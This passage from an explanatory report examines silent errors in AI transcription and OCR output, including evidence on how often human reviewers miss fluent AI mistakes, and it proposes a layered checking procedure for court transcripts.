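| Pages | Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary prompt | Qwen3-VL-4B, no-correction prompt | Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary prompt | Qwen3.5-4B, no-correction prompt |
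|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.29% | 0.66% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Scrambled words | 2.33% | 1.73% | 1.73% | 1.38% |
| Lookalike letters | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.88% | 1.44% |
| Random letters | 1.98% | 1.79% | 0.99% | 0.84% |

The instruction lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's total error rate by 0.60 points on scrambled pages but raised it by 0.37 on clean ones. If these changes held across a whole archive, the instruction would reduce this model's errors only if more than 38% of the pages were as badly misspelled as the scrambled test pages. For Qwen3.5-4B the threshold would be about 20%. An archive might still accept more errors in total if fewer of them were silent corrections, but the total error rate doesn't distinguish silent corrections from other errors.

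How much the instruction increases errors on clean pages is also uncertain. When Lee and colleagues kept the instruction and turned on the models' reasoning mode, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages fell back to 0.29%, although the model produced no reasoning text. Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose to 0.44%. An incidental difference between the runs may therefore explain part of the change.

Choosing a different system can make more difference than changing the prompt. For literal copies, Lee and colleagues recommend traditional OCR or a carefully chosen document-reading model. Without any special instruction, one such model, MinerU2.5-Pro, had a total error rate of about 0.8% on scrambled pages. It also scored highest, at 99%, when the team extracted product codes from real documents.

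A buyer can run a similar test by planting altered words in its own documents. Across 12 systems, the ones most disrupted by random letters tended to do worst on the product codes, with a rank correlation of −0.76. The test can mislead, since Qwen3-VL-4B had a middling result on the altered pages but the worst score on the codes.

### Recordings, timestamps and doubtful words

For speech, the most important safeguard is to keep the recording, with timestamps that link the transcript to it.

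Timestamps might also help software find errors. If someone speaks for two seconds and the transcript has no words at that point, the recognizer may have dropped some. Words timestamped during silence may be fabricated. Neither check would detect "Thompson" in place of "Thomsen", and recognizers' timestamps are not always precise enough to reveal a missing "not".

Many recognizers also give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an editing program can underline the words with low scores. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested how well these scores identify errors. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine speech systems and chose the cutoff that worked best for each transcript. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the words below the cutoff were wrong, and the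 cutoff caught 36% to 64% of the errors, depending on the system. A real user would do worse, because finding the best cutoff requires knowing where the errors are.

These figures also leave out missing words, which have no confidence score because they aren't in the transcript. Underlining can't flag a "not" that the recognizer dropped. A common name that replaces a rare one may get a high score, since the score partly reflects how likely the word is.

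Kuhn and colleagues then tested whether underlining helps people correct transcripts. Thirty-six native German speakers each corrected three transcripts, with word error rates of about 6%, while the recording played once. Their corrections reduced the error rate by 47% with no underlining, 48% with about 4% of the words underlined, and 45% with 13% to 21% underlined. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

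Participants were more likely to change an error if it was among the 4% of words that were underlined. Since the total didn't improve, the underlining may have drawn their attention away from other errors. Ten of the 16 people who commented on the feature found it irritating.

Underlining would probably be even less useful in a very accurate transcript. If a 10,000-word transcript had ten errors and software underlined 4% of the words, the reviewer would have to check 400 words to find perhaps five of the errors.

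### Comparing independent transcripts

Another way to find doubtful words is to produce two transcripts separately and have software list the differences. Researchers who type data from paper forms use the same method, called double entry. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, 412 undergraduates looked for errors planted in 20 data sheets. Double entry was substantially more accurate than checking by eye, though slower. *Unreliable numbers* cites experiments in which checking by eye left 30 times as many errors as double entry.

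Double entry works well because typists' slips are mostly random, so two typists seldom make the same slip in the same place. It even works when one person types everything twice, according to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of data from clinical trials. However, a speech recognizer that writes "Thompson" for "Thomsen" may well do so again on a second run, and another company's system may have learned the same substitution from similar training data. Seven recognizers in the tests on earnings calls had thirteen invented words and phrases in common.

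Suppose two systems each make ten silent edits in a transcript, and four of these are the same. Software that compares the two transcripts would list the twelve places where only one system made an edit, and someone could check those against the recording. The list would not include the four shared edits, which are likely to be the most plausible.

A second system of a different kind should share fewer errors with the first. One option is wav2vec 2.0, which tends to spell words as they sound when used without a language model. Its many misspellings would make the list of differences long, so a court would have to test whether the extra edits found this way are worth the time. For scanned pages, an archive could compare the output of a vision-language model with that of traditional OCR in the same way.

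### A strict transcript and a readable version

Some users need a readable text and may tidy a strict transcript themselves if an office offers nothing else. Scholarly editors have long solved this problem by producing two versions. A diplomatic transcription reproduces a manuscript's spelling, abbreviations and deletions, while a reading text modernizes the spelling and expands the abbreviations. The Text Encoding Initiative, a standard for digital editions, lets editors store an original reading alongside its correction in the same file.

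A court could do the same with testimony:

| Version | Text of one answer |
|---|---|
| Strict | "He, um, he come in at nine, no, ten. I'm not sure it was him." |
| Readable | "He came in at ten. I'm not sure it was him." |

The strict version is the record, and lawyers quote only from it. The readable version uses the same line numbers as the strict version, so anyone can find the original wording. A language model can draft the readable version, because an error there doesn't change the record. But every page of the readable version should be clearly labeled, since people will copy parts of it into other documents.

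The order of work matters because an editor can remove hesitations from a strict transcript to make a readable version, but cannot restore them without the recording. If a speech recognizer removes hesitations by default, the court has only a readable version, even if the file is labeled a strict transcript.

### How often people catch errors

Every safeguard for transcribed speech ultimately depends on a person checking the transcript against the recording. Zhou and colleagues followed the 217 medical notes through two rounds of review in 2016. A speech recognizer produced the drafts, professional transcriptionists edited them, and the doctors who had dictated the notes reviewed and signed them. To find the remaining errors, the researchers made a reference transcript of each dictation by playing it repeatedly at different speeds.

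The drafts contained 7.4 errors per 100 words. The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors, but the doctors removed only 29% of those left. Of the signed notes, 42% contained at least one error, and 8% contained one that could have affected the patient's care. In one note, a doctor dictated a prescription for the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The recognizer dropped "PRN", and neither reviewer restored it. The resulting prescription looked normal, but under it the patient would take an opioid around the clock.

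The transcriptionists probably succeeded largely because many of the errors in the drafts were obvious, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial". Modern recognizers make fewer such mistakes, so a larger share of their errors will resemble the missing "PRN". The doctors' rate of 29% may therefore be a better guide to how many fluent errors a reviewer catches, though they relied partly on memory and often signed a note a day or more after dictating it. They removed 24% of the errors that involved missing words and 32% of the others, which fits the view in *For the record* that omissions are especially hard to notice.

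Doctors did little better with fluent AI drafts. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* (PC Med Project) describes a simulation, published by Biro and others in 2025, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

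| Reviewers | What they could check against | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionists (Zhou and colleagues) | The dictation | 94% |
| Doctors signing notes (Zhou and colleagues) | Mainly memory | 29% |
| 36 volunteers (Kuhn and colleagues) | The recording, played once | 45–48% |
| 20 doctors (Biro and others) | The patient's message and medical knowledge | 25–35% |

The rates come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't measure how much each source of evidence helps. None of these experiments tested the same people on the same errors with and without the chance to replay the recording. Replaying must help with words that go by too quickly, but most of the participants in Harrington's experiment left "Yeah I know" uncorrected even with the audio.

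People checking an AI transcript may do better if they listen to the recording before they read the transcript. The evidence comes from radiology, where *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

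A draft transcript suggests to reviewers what the recording contains, and they have good reason to trust one with a single error per 1,000 words. The size of the effect in mammogram reading may not carry over, because hearing a word is a different skill. But it is easy to hide the draft while someone listens to a disputed passage, and forensic transcribers already take similar precautions.

### A procedure for one transcript

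The following procedure combines these safeguards for a 10,000-word transcript that initially contains ten silent edits. No one has tested the procedure as a whole, and the catch rates are assumptions.

1. **Protect the recording.** The court saves the original audio, calculates its hash and stores both where nobody can change them.
2. **Make a strict draft.** A clerk turns off any setting that removes hesitations, skips text-only post-correction and saves the raw output with its timestamps. The clerk also notes the name and version of the software.
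3. **Compare a second system.** Software lists every difference between the draft and a transcript from a different kind of recognizer. A listener hears each passage before seeing either version, writes down the words and marks anything unclear as inaudible. If the second system differs at six of the ten edits and the listener fixes 90% of those, 4.6 remain on average.
4. **Have two people check the whole recording.** They work on separate copies and don't discuss them. They pay particular attention to negations, names, numbers, short answers, hedges and speaker labels. If each catches 80% of the edits independently, both will miss 4%, or about 0.2 edits.
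5. **Settle the differences.** Software compares the two corrected copies, and a third person listens to each passage where they differ.
6. **Lock the strict version.** The person responsible certifies it, and the court stores its hash. An editor can then make a readable version in a separate file.

| Stage | Silent edits left, on average | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 10 | Below 0.01% |
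| After comparing two systems | 4.6 | 1% |
| After one full check | 0.9 | 40% |
| After two independent full checks | 0.2 | 83% |

The last row assumes that the third person settles every difference correctly and that the two checkers don't tend to miss the same edits. If 10% of fluent edits got past both checkers instead of 4%, the chance of a clean transcript would fall to 63%.

The two corrected copies also provide a rough estimate of what both checkers missed. If the first person finds n₁ edits, the second finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

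n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if two people each find four edits and three are the same, the estimated total is 4 × 4 / 3, or about 5.3. Together they have found five, so about 0.3 probably remain. With so few edits, the estimate for one transcript is unreliable, but a court could add up the counts from many hearings. The estimate will still be too low if both people miss the same plausible errors.

The court can measure how many edits its checkers catch by planting known ones in their working copies, such as deleting a "not" or changing a surname to a more common one. If a checker finds 16 of 20, the catch rate is about 80%, though with a sample this small it could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Before anyone certifies the transcript, software must restore the original wording wherever an edit was planted and check against its list of planted edits that none remain.
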